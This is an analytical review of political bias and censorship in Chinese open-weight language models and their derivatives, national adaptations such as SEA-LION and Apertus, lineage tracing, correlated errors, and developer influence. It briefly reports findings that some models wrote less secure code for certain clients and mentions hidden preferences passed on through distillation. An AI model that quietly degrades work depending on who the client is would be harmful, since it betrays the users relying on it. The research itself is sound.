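Hirundo's evidence for a political cause comes from its corrected version of the model, which it trained further to remove alignment with the Communist Party. Censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, and all three security gaps stopped being statistically significant. Since Hirundo ran the original model itself, the gaps must have come from the weights, but it's less certain that the political content caused them. Any further training might have disturbed such a small effect. To test for this, Hirundo needed a second copy with an equal amount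 of training on an unrelated subject. In another comparison, the corrected model's code for the American contractor still differed significantly from its code for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as a reaction to the type of organisation and no longer to the country.

### Corrected versions

Open weights let other people try to remove a model's censorship. An early example was Perplexity's R1-1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. In October 2026, Interpretic published an edited version of Qwen3.8-27B. Of 113 sensitive questions, the original model gave censored answers to 98 and the edited one to 4. Interpretic describes its method only as a targeted edit of the weights and provides no paper or code. It also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

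Nous Research used ordinary fine-tuning to train the same Qwen model on answers from Inkling, an open-weight American model. It has published the corrected version, Arete-27B, along with its training data and test questions. The share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's position fell from 22% to 0.9%, or from about 177 of the 803 to 7. Nous Research made two passes over about 26 million tokens of training data, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

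Factual accuracy improved much less, from an average of 2.32 to 2.98 on a five-point scale. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning.

Nous Research also says it set out to "reinforce Western values", and Hirundo calls its method "Westernization". A model becomes more accurate when it stops repeating Beijing's account of Tiananmen, but teaching it an American view of how governments should regulate the internet only replaces one political position with another, and a company in Nairobi may not want either. Developers who use a corrected model take on the judgement of whoever corrected it, along with any bias left from the original.

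Neither company has shown that its correction works in more than one language. Interpretic tested political questions only in Chinese, while Nous Research's training and test prompts were all in English, according to the Korean summary *Arete-27B* (2026). SpeechMap's results for the older Qwen3 models suggest that language matters, because those models censored most thoroughly in Chinese, somewhat less in English, and inconsistently in Finnish. A correction taught in English could therefore leave much of the Chinese behaviour in place. Each company could easily check this by running its model on the other's questions.

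There is some evidence that corrections are incomplete. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen had a weaker pro-China lean than the originals, but that the original lean could still appear. It's also unclear whether corrections last. The experiments on rebound suggest that fine-tuning on unrelated data might bring back some of the old answers, and neither company has published a test of this.

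## Derivatives in use: national models, commercial products and shared errors

Nous Research and Interpretic wanted to change how Qwen answers questions about China. The makers of national and regional models want to replace much more of what a base model has learned, so that it has better information about whole languages and cultures. Some start from a foreign open-weight model and train it further on local text. Others train from scratch, which costs far more but lets them choose all the data.

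### Singapore's models on foreign bases

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. *SEA-LION*, its paper on version 3, argues that research on language models centres on English and leaves these languages under-represented. The programme built one version 3 model on Meta's Llama and another on Google's Gemma. Late in 2025 it built a version 4 model on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) described as a move away from Meta. It also built a version 4 model on Gemma 3 27B, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, so it did not rely on a single supplier.

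Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore version received another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages, TechNode reported. That addition equals about 0.3% of the original training text, but it is nearly 4,000 times as much as Nous Research used to change Qwen's political answers. The extra training could therefore change the model a lot, though probably only in the languages and subjects it covers.

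The May 2026 version of SEA-LION depends on two Alibaba models. According to AI Singapore's documentation page, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, the team started from Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to imitate a much larger Alibaba model on a set of Southeast Asian instructions. The team also kept Qwen's tokeniser, so text in some languages may still take extra tokens. The new model learned from the larger model's output probabilities as well as its text, as in the experiments that passed on a hidden preference for bears.

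AI Singapore tests its models on translation, summarisation, reasoning, toxicity detection and cultural knowledge, among other things. None of the tests it lists for version 4.5 covers politics. It also warns in the documentation that it did no safety training and that developers should do their own.

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* reported that the Qwen-based version 4 ranked first on a Southeast Asian leaderboard among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. The rank is evidence that the finished model is good at the leaderboard's tasks, but not of how much the Singapore training contributed, because Qwen3-32B may have scored well before that training.

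Researchers could ask both versions of Singapore's SEA-LION 4, and the Qwen and Gemma models they were built from, the same questions about the South China Sea. If the two versions differed from each other about as much as their base models did, the adaptation would have left the political content mostly unchanged.

### Whether adaptation adds local knowledge

Models adapted to a language get better at using it, but it's harder to tell whether they also learn more about the places where it's spoken. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Masked Advantage*. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Only some of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture.

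They estimated a model's ability θ separately for each type of question and each language, using the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question. The local gap is a model's ability on cultural questions in the local language minus its ability on the same questions in English. Calculating the same difference for the general questions shows how much better or worse the model handles the language overall. Subtracting this general gap from the local gap leaves what Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge gap. It is positive if switching to the local language helps more, or hurts less, on cultural questions than on general ones.

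They compared five adapted models with the average of general-purpose models in the same language:

| Adapted model | Language | Local gap | Average model's local gap | Knowledge gap | Average model's knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | Greek | 0.39 | −0.26 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | 0.48 | −0.26 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | 0.75 | 0.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
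| PersianMind | Persian | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

For a cultural question that a model would answer correctly half the time in English, a local gap of 0.39 raises its accuracy in Greek to 60%, while a gap of −0.26 lowers it to 44%. All five adapted models had a better local gap than the average model, but the knowledge gap was larger than average only for Greek and Polish. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added cultural knowledge in those two languages, and that in Persian and Arabic it mainly improved the models' command of the language.

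The conclusion about added knowledge is too strong, because both gaps compare a model's performance with its own performance in English. If the extra training weakened Krikri's knowledge of Greek culture in English, both gaps would grow even if the model learned nothing new about Greece. The baseline is an average of other models, so the table doesn't measure what Krikri gained over the Llama model it started from. The adapted group also includes models made by continued pretraining, which uses far more text than ordinary fine-tuning.

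Two models from the United Arab Emirates that were pretrained from scratch had an average knowledge gap of 1.25 in Arabic, more than twice AceGPT's. This result favours training from scratch, but it compares only two models with one, and they differ in many other ways.

*MSQA* (2026), a test of short factual questions drawn from local sources rather than translated, found a similar advantage in French. CroissantLLM, a small model oriented towards French, answered 13.1% correctly, compared with 3.6% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Both models still got most answers wrong, so a company would be unwise to rely on either for facts about France.

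Continued pretraining can teach a model about a culture. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), a paper about Japanese folklore, cites seven studies, covering many communities, that found it effective. It is often unclear how much a particular national model learned, because few developers publish the base model's scores next to their own.

### Switzerland's model from scratch

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and published the scripts that prepare the training data, so outsiders can check what went in.

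They also wrote a test of Swiss knowledge in English and Switzerland's four national languages. Here are the scores of the pretrained models on that test, on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE):

| Model | General knowledge | Regional knowledge | Swiss knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 48.8 | 58.5 |
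| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 53.9 | 63.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3 | 69.7 | 72.7 |

Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, beat the larger version of the Swiss model Apertus by 12.5 points on questions about Switzerland. The two have about the same number of parameters, but Qwen is better at nearly everything, which is probably the main reason. Among the small models, Apertus was 10 points behind Qwen on general knowledge but only 2 behind on Swiss knowledge, and slightly ahead on regional knowledge. Broader training data seems to help a model do better on local questions than its general ability would predict, but it doesn't make up for a large gap in that ability.

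Apertus is also less Swiss than its origin suggests. An appendix to the Apertus report lists possible Swiss data that the team did not use in pretraining. A Swiss company that wants correct answers about cantonal law might do better with Qwen, but one that wants to know what data the model was trained on, or needs text in Romansh, has good reasons to prefer Apertus.

### Values and politics after adaptation

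It is harder for a language model to match a country's values than to get facts about it right. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' answers to value questionnaires with those of more than 700 people recruited in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The models included regional models and models fine-tuned for a particular culture. Telling a model which culture or person to represent brought its answers closer to the community's, but the answers of a random subset of the community's members were still much closer.

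The models' answers also varied less than people's did. They were usually closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. In Singapore, they were closer to the views of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to those of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

It isn't obvious what a national model should match. On one questionnaire, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. A Singaporean model that reproduced the national average exactly could still be a poor match for a retired Eurasian woman. Yao and colleagues also found that models were closer to what people believed their community thought than to what those people thought themselves. Training a model on statements about "what Koreans value" could widen that gap.

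There is less evidence on political answers. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) argues that research on the foreign influence of Chinese models should include their derivatives, but few published studies compare a national model's political answers with those of its base model. Models trained specifically to change the base model's politics, such as Arete-27B, are better documented.

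An early informal test suggested that less targeted training can also reduce Chinese censorship. In 2024 the developer Leonard Lin tried some Qwen 2-based Dolphin models, part of a series fine-tuned to remove refusals. Willison (2024) quotes his impression that they did not have significant Chinese censorship. Ozerov later found that the original lean could still appear in some fine-tuned versions of Qwen, which is a reason to be cautious about Lin's result.

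Lin's tests also show that a short audit can easily mislead. Qwen 2 said that Taiwan had never been a country when he asked about its political status, but described a self-governed entity when he asked it to tell him about Taiwan. Someone who checked a derivative with only the second question would have seen nothing to correct.

### Commercial products

Companies have less reason than public programmes to name the model they started from, especially if they want customers to think they built their own. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0, which has about 700 billion parameters, as Japan's most powerful self-developed model. BestHub's *Japan's 'Self‑Developed' 700B AI Model* reports that within hours developers found a line in its configuration file that named the architecture of DeepSeek V3. BestHub concluded that the model was just a Japanese fine-tuning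 of DeepSeek's.

Rakuten may well have fine-tuned DeepSeek's model, but the line in the configuration file doesn't prove it. A configuration file describes a model's design, and a company could use DeepSeek's published design but train its own weights from scratch. That is so expensive for a model of this size that fine-tuning is likelier. Comparing the two sets of weights would give much better evidence. There seems to be no public test of whether Rakuten's model gives DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, which is what would matter to its users.

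Coding assistants have produced similar disputes. When the American company Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention a base model. A user found an internal name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi and said its own training accounted for about three quarters of the computing power used to produce the finished model.

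Cognition, another American company, said that it had trained its coding model SWE-1.5 on top of a leading open-source model, but did not name the base model at launch. Outsiders inferred from SWE-1.5's behaviour that the base was one of the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Behaviour is weak evidence of which model another was built on, because a model trained on another model's answers can learn to output that model's name as its own.

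Cursor's three-quarters figure measures effort and gives little indication of how much of Kimi survived. If the training rewarded working code, it may have changed answers about Tiananmen very little, since the reward didn't cover them. Few users would notice, because they ask a coding assistant for code. Insecure code is a more relevant risk. Hirundo and Booz Allen found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code for certain clients. Their published results cover the underlying models, and nobody seems to have published the same test on Composer or SWE-1.5. Customers therefore can't tell whether such a weakness was there to begin with, or whether further training removed it.

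### How researchers trace a model's ancestry

The simplest way to find a model's parent is to read its page on Hugging Face, where the uploader can name the base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* uses these entries to build its family trees. About two thirds of the 1.86 million models had a documentation page, or model card. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained a phrase indicating that software had written them. The records are therefore poorest for the models furthest from the original maker, which are often the ones people use directly.

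Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for the licence and for the method used to make a model from its parent were empty. The team trained classifiers to fill in the missing entries from each model's tags and the setting names in its configuration file. A quantized model, for example, usually has settings that its parent lacks. With these predictions, the number of chains of derived models with a method listed for every step rose from 31,795 to 131,788. Most of the new chains rely on predictions that nobody has checked with the uploaders.

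Poor records also affect estimates of which countries' models people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers' models received 17.1% of the downloads and American developers' models 15.8%, while those from unaffiliated users and international online groups together received more than half. But many of those groups repackage other people's models. When a volunteer group uploads a compressed copy of a Qwen model, its downloads count for the group, although Alibaba trained the weights. If downloads were counted by who trained the weights, both countries' shares would probably be larger.

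Qwen was the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models that developers created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that concentration among developers started to rise again in 2025 after falling for years. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Even a complete record of which models were built on which would therefore often lead to a base model with undisclosed training data.

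When the weights are public, researchers can compare them to check whether two models are related, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the distance between weights identified every pair of parent and child, but not which model was the parent. This comparison isn't possible for a product that customers can reach only over the internet, so Ogawa and colleagues also developed a method that uses only the probabilities a model gives to chosen answers.

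Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises a model's probability for the answers it trained on, and that later descendants keep some of this increase. For each task, they take the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the correct answers and subtract the same figure for a possible parent f. Call this difference δ. The score for f being the parent of m is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

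where δ₁ is the largest difference across tasks, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest. Suppose m is f after fine-tuning on CV scoring. The differences might be 0.40 for CVs, 0.01 for translation and −0.02 for mathematics, for a score of 0.38. With the two models swapped, every sign flips and the score is −0.38, which is how the method identifies the parent. If f were really the grandparent, two tasks would show large increases, say 0.40 and 0.30, and the score would be only 0.10. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

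Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they had built from Llama and Qwen models. With the original training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 62% for a method based on how similar the models' outputs are. With new examples of the same tasks, the figures were 56% and 51%. Guessing that every model descends directly from the original would have been right 32% of the time.

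The tests were also easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew the original model, had every model in the tree, and had a complete list of the tasks. They also excluded merged models, which have more than one parent. Someone trying to find out what a coding assistant was built on usually has none of these advantages, so a company's own admission is still the best evidence.

### What family resemblance means

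*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that models from the same family resemble each other, and borrows terms such as "genetic similarity" from biology. The researchers compared descriptions of the models and did not test their answers, so the finding does not show that derivatives inherit their parents' biases. They took the text that Hugging Face stores about each model, such as its licence, languages, task and tags, and turned it into a list of numbers, giving more weight to rare terms. They measured the similarity between two models as the cosine between their lists.

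Two models can therefore be nearly identical on this measure but behave very differently. Arete-27B and the Qwen model it started from could easily have the same licence, task and architecture tags, yet they give very different answers about China. Conversely, a compressed copy may have a different licence and new tags but still give almost the same answers as the original.

On this measure, models with the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent, a pattern that random copying errors would not produce. Developers seem to change descriptions in the same direction, for example by listing fewer languages. Derivatives drift strongly towards listing English, even when the parent lists many languages. If these lists reflect what the models can do, derivatives may serve speakers of smaller languages less well than their base models do. But developers may just be listing the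 languages they tested.

### When many products share a base

Gaps in the records also mean that customers may buy from different companies without knowing that the products share a base model. Suppose ten employers each use an AI tool to screen applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The probability that all ten reject a particular good applicant is 1 in 10 if the tools are identical, but 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, if they make independent mistakes.

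Good applicants are wrongly rejected once on average, whether the employers' tools are independent or identical. With independent tools, about 65% are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all get past some of the employers. With identical tools, 10% are rejected by every employer and the other 90% by none. An employer that audits only its own tool finds a 10% error rate in both cases.

Real tools are somewhere in between, but a little overlap goes a long way. Suppose the ten tools give one shared verdict for a tenth of applicants and independent verdicts for the rest. The probability that all ten reject a good applicant is then

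0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is 1 in 100, which is 100 million times the figure for fully independent tools.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a tool can hurt the employers as well, even if it is more accurate than what they used before. Suppose two firms in turn each hire one of three applicants, two strong and one weak. A shared algorithm ranks the weak applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. Since the firms hire the top two applicants on the same list, one of them hires the weak applicant 40% of the time.

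Now suppose each firm makes its own, slightly less accurate ranking, which puts the weak applicant first 12% of the time, second 32% and last 56%. The firm that chooses first hires the weak applicant 12% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm chooses between one strong and one weak applicant, and ranks the weak one higher 28% of the time (12% plus half of 32%). The chance that either firm hires the weak applicant is therefore 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.28, or about 37%. The firms do better collectively with the less accurate method because the second firm uses an independent ranking.

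In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For ten identical hiring tools that each fail 10% of applicants, this ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.1¹⁰, or a billion. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted it.

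That fits the evidence on fine-tuning. If ten employers each fine-tune Qwen on their own hiring decisions, their tools may disagree about most applicants but still agree about qualifications that rarely appear in any employer's records. Applicants of a kind that employers have rarely seen would then be the most likely to meet the same mistake everywhere. No experiment has tested this directly, though a test would only require fine-tuning one base model on several companies' data and comparing the errors.

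### How much models' errors overlap

Using different base models should make errors more independent, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

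Errors were more similar when models came from the same company or had the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both. An employer that replaces a Chinese model with an equally good American one may therefore see more of the same errors than it expects.

Some of this overlap may come from the test questions. A good test has tempting wrong answers, and people would often choose the same ones too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of recorded errors as models improve. The 60% is therefore not a good estimate of how often two hiring tools would reject the same good applicant.

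Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a related problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. They measured

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how much two models agree and c_exp is how much they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. If two models agree on 85% of questions and their accuracy alone predicts 75%, k is 0.4. They also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so the trend isn't just a result of higher scores.

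The overlap extends to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models from different families to write 50 metaphors each about time. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and some also learn from each other's answers, a link that can't be found by tracing which model's weights another was built on. Different brand names, or even different base models, therefore don't guarantee different mistakes. An employer that wants a second opinion on its applicants should measure how often two tools reject the same good candidates.

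## Evidence on whether the people who build a model shape its outputs

If a hundred hiring tools run on one base model, the people who built that model have some influence over every shortlist. The make-up of the team matters only if a different team would have built a noticeably different model. Researchers have studied whether it would much less than they have studied what happens to a model after its release. People also use "the make-up of a team" to mean at least four different things, which confuses the debate.

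People who say that a model's builders shape its outputs may mean the developers' demographics, such as their gender, ethnicity, religion and nationality. They may also mean the developers' discipline and professional culture, which affects what they regard as good writing or a fair test. Or they may mean the employer's aims, such as which customers it wants and which scandals it wants to avoid, or the law the team works under.

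Developers' backgrounds and the conditions they work under can change independently. A company could hire as many women as men and keep the same data, customers and legal duties. An engineer who moves from Alibaba in Hangzhou to Google in California keeps the same nationality and education but has a different employer and must follow different laws.

| Meaning | A decision it could affect | A comparison that would isolate it |
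|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Which tests somebody thinks to run | Mixed and uniform teams with the same data, employer and law |
| Discipline and culture | Which text counts as good quality | Teams of engineers and teams of linguists, say, at one company |
| Employer's aims | What the guide for raters rewards | Different companies in one country |
| Law | Which subjects the model avoids | One company before and after a change in the law |

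### Which text counts as good

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 using a classifier trained to recognise good text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from its published description. They trained their version to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web. It gives each new page a quality score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pages that more closely resemble the first group.

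They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, because a school's location gives some information about who writes for its paper. Articles from larger schools and from schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher. Each effect was modest by itself. For instance, where local house prices were twice as high, scores were one percentage point higher.

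The effects add up, though. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between two schools that are otherwise alike if one is in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and the other is in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. But all the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

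Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered scores by 5 points. The filter's scores did not reliably reflect accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored similarly. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

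The filter's preferences come from its reference texts, so they don't require a prejudiced engineer. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in their copy of the Reddit collection supplied 75% of its documents, with British and American news sites the most common. A team of women from rural Montana who followed the same method would have built the same filter. They might have noticed sooner that it gave low scores to newspapers like their own, but nobody has tested that. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of developers' professional habits than about the effect of their demographics. It examined only the filter, so it doesn't show how much of the preference would reach a model's answers.

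The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, used a cruder filter, deleting any page that contained a word on a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the deleted text in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. This could happen without anyone intending it. A list meant to catch pornography may also catch a sexual health page for gay men, because both use some of the same words.

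More recently, *Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluated the effect of 16 filters on African American Language and found it better represented in the unfiltered part of C4. Several of these filters still use Wikipedia as a model of good text, while others rely on a language model's judgement. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a public training dataset, was trained on ratings of educational value from Meta's Llama 3 70B. One company's model can therefore influence which web pages another company's model is trained on, even without passing on any weights or written answers. If Llama's ratings undervalue a dialect, the new model will be trained on less of it, whoever is on the team that builds it.

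### Raters and the guides they follow

The people who rate answers for preference training are often contractors, so a company's engineers can be diverse when its raters are not, or the reverse. The mix of raters matters when groups disagree. Suppose 60% of one group prefer answer A to answer B, but only 30% of another group do. If nine raters in ten belong to the first group, A gets 57% of the votes. With equal numbers from each group, A gets 45%, and training on the majority preference would push the model towards B. If most people in both groups prefer A, no mix would change the winner.

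Raters' judgments of toxicity sometimes differ along demographic and political lines. Gururangan and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues of Perspective, a popular tool for detecting hate speech. The tool's classifications matched the attitudes of raters who were conservative white women, and these raters tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

Recent work suggests that raters' backgrounds don't affect every kind of judgement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two actions in everyday situations, with ten people judging each situation. Different demographic groups chose the action that displayed a given trait at similar rates. This is some evidence against a strong effect of background, but the rates are averages over many situations, so two groups could have the same average while choosing opposite actions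 in half of them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistent individual raters were in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a company couldn't use them to screen out unreliable raters. The result doesn't show whether groups prefer different answers, because a rater can be consistent and still have a strong political preference.

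Working conditions may also affect a model's outputs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether a person's ratings change with their state while they work. If tired raters favor short answers, for example, the length of their shifts could affect the model as much as who the raters are. The employer sets both the shift length and the rating guidelines.

Outsiders usually can't see how a company's raters and guides affected a model, but they can compare its pretrained and post-trained versions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven open-weight model families, each from a different company, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.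 They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, then kept the 31 scenarios in which the models' preferences were most coherent.

The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model sides with China. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the English results for the Chinese companies:

| Company and model | Pretrained | Post-trained | Change |
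|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models (from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral) moved against China, so six of the seven models shifted in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the maker's region. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

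The data do not fully support the title. The study has no information about who worked at these companies. Post-training also uses a lot of data, such as sample answers that another model may have written. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them. A pretrained model may also have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. "The maker's direction" is also an odd description for the Western models, since moving against China isn't the same as favouring one's own country. Mistral's model was biased against France in English and favoured it only in French.

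Qwen's preference also depends on the test. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and it picked China barely more often than China's opponent. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects that Chinese companies have most reason to control, so a neutral score here doesn't contradict Conmy's finding that a newer pretrained Qwen already had considerable censorship.

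The differences among the Chinese companies may be the most useful result. All four are subject to Chinese law and recruit from much the same workforce, yet their finished models range from mildly against China to strongly for it. Nationality and law can't explain that range by themselves, so the companies' aims, data and methods presumably account for much of it.

### Four hundred engineers with one task

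Only one large experiment has directly compared biased programmers with biased data. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts a person's maths score from the biographical details in a job application. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 new people, for 8.2 million predictions in total. The scores came from an international OECD test of adult skills, so the researchers knew each person's actual score.

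About 80% of the engineers were students in a machine learning course at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers. The students had 1.2 years of work experience on average and the freelancers 3.9. Of the whole group, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, they planned to hire 200 freelancers, but the final study had 60, so the study is mostly evidence about people early in their careers.

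The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skewed sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Skewed sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Skewed sample | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples |

The skewed sample had a realistic selection bias against women. Selection bias occurs when the people in the data differ systematically from those the algorithm will judge, for example when a company has test scores only for the applicants it hired. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each condition. They included matched pairs of male and female candidates to measure discrimination directly.

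Biased data caused most of the bias. The researchers assigned the data at random, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of existing products. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with the representative sample worked longer and responded more to the rewards, probably because extra effort achieved more.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood and applied it. But most who received it didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

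Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on the Implicit Association Test wrote less biased code. The test measured how strongly the engineers associated men with careers. The paper is a four-page summary of a longer manuscript and doesn't report how large a difference the experiment could have missed. Only about 20 of the engineers were Black or Latino, and they were spread over four conditions, so the experiment could have missed a large difference for that group. The result for gender is firmer because more than 100 of the engineers were women.

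Prediction errors were also correlated within the builders' demographic groups, especially among men, so two men's algorithms tended to be wrong about the same people. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each algorithm's errors have a variance of 100, and the errors of two algorithms have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

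100 × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging lowers the variance only to 90 if the correlation is 0.8, but to 60 if it is 0.2. If both algorithms score women 5 points too low, however, the average does too. Since the algorithms built by men and by women were about equally biased, as far as the experiment could tell, combining them should improve accuracy more than fairness.

Several reports got this wrong. VentureBeat corrected its headline and text after misinterpreting the paper, but the article's URL still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. The corrected text describes the correlated errors fairly well, but then confuses error with bias by concluding that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". In the MIT article *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, Klein (2020) reported that biased data and biased programmers had both affected the outcomes. She attributed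 this to the interaction between data, effort and incentives, which concerns how hard the engineers worked and has little to do with their prejudices.

The experiment also differs considerably from building a language model. Each engineer worked alone, and the researchers combined the predictions afterwards. A team that produces one model doesn't automatically average its members' judgements, and may do what its most senior member wants. More importantly, the researchers had already chosen the data, the quantity to predict and the measure of success. At a company that makes base models, developers choose all of these, and their backgrounds could well influence those choices more than how they write code.

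### Nineteen Bengali datasets and their makers

In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) studied cases where developers did choose their own data. The researchers searched for every available dataset for Bengali sentiment analysis (classifying text as positive or negative) and found 19. They produced 38 models by using each dataset to fine-tune two pretrained models: mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali.

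The test used matched pairs of sentences that suggested different genders, religions or nationalities. Bangladeshis usually call water *pani* and Indian Bengalis usually call it *jol*. One of the fine-tuned models gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a positivity score of 0.98 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*.

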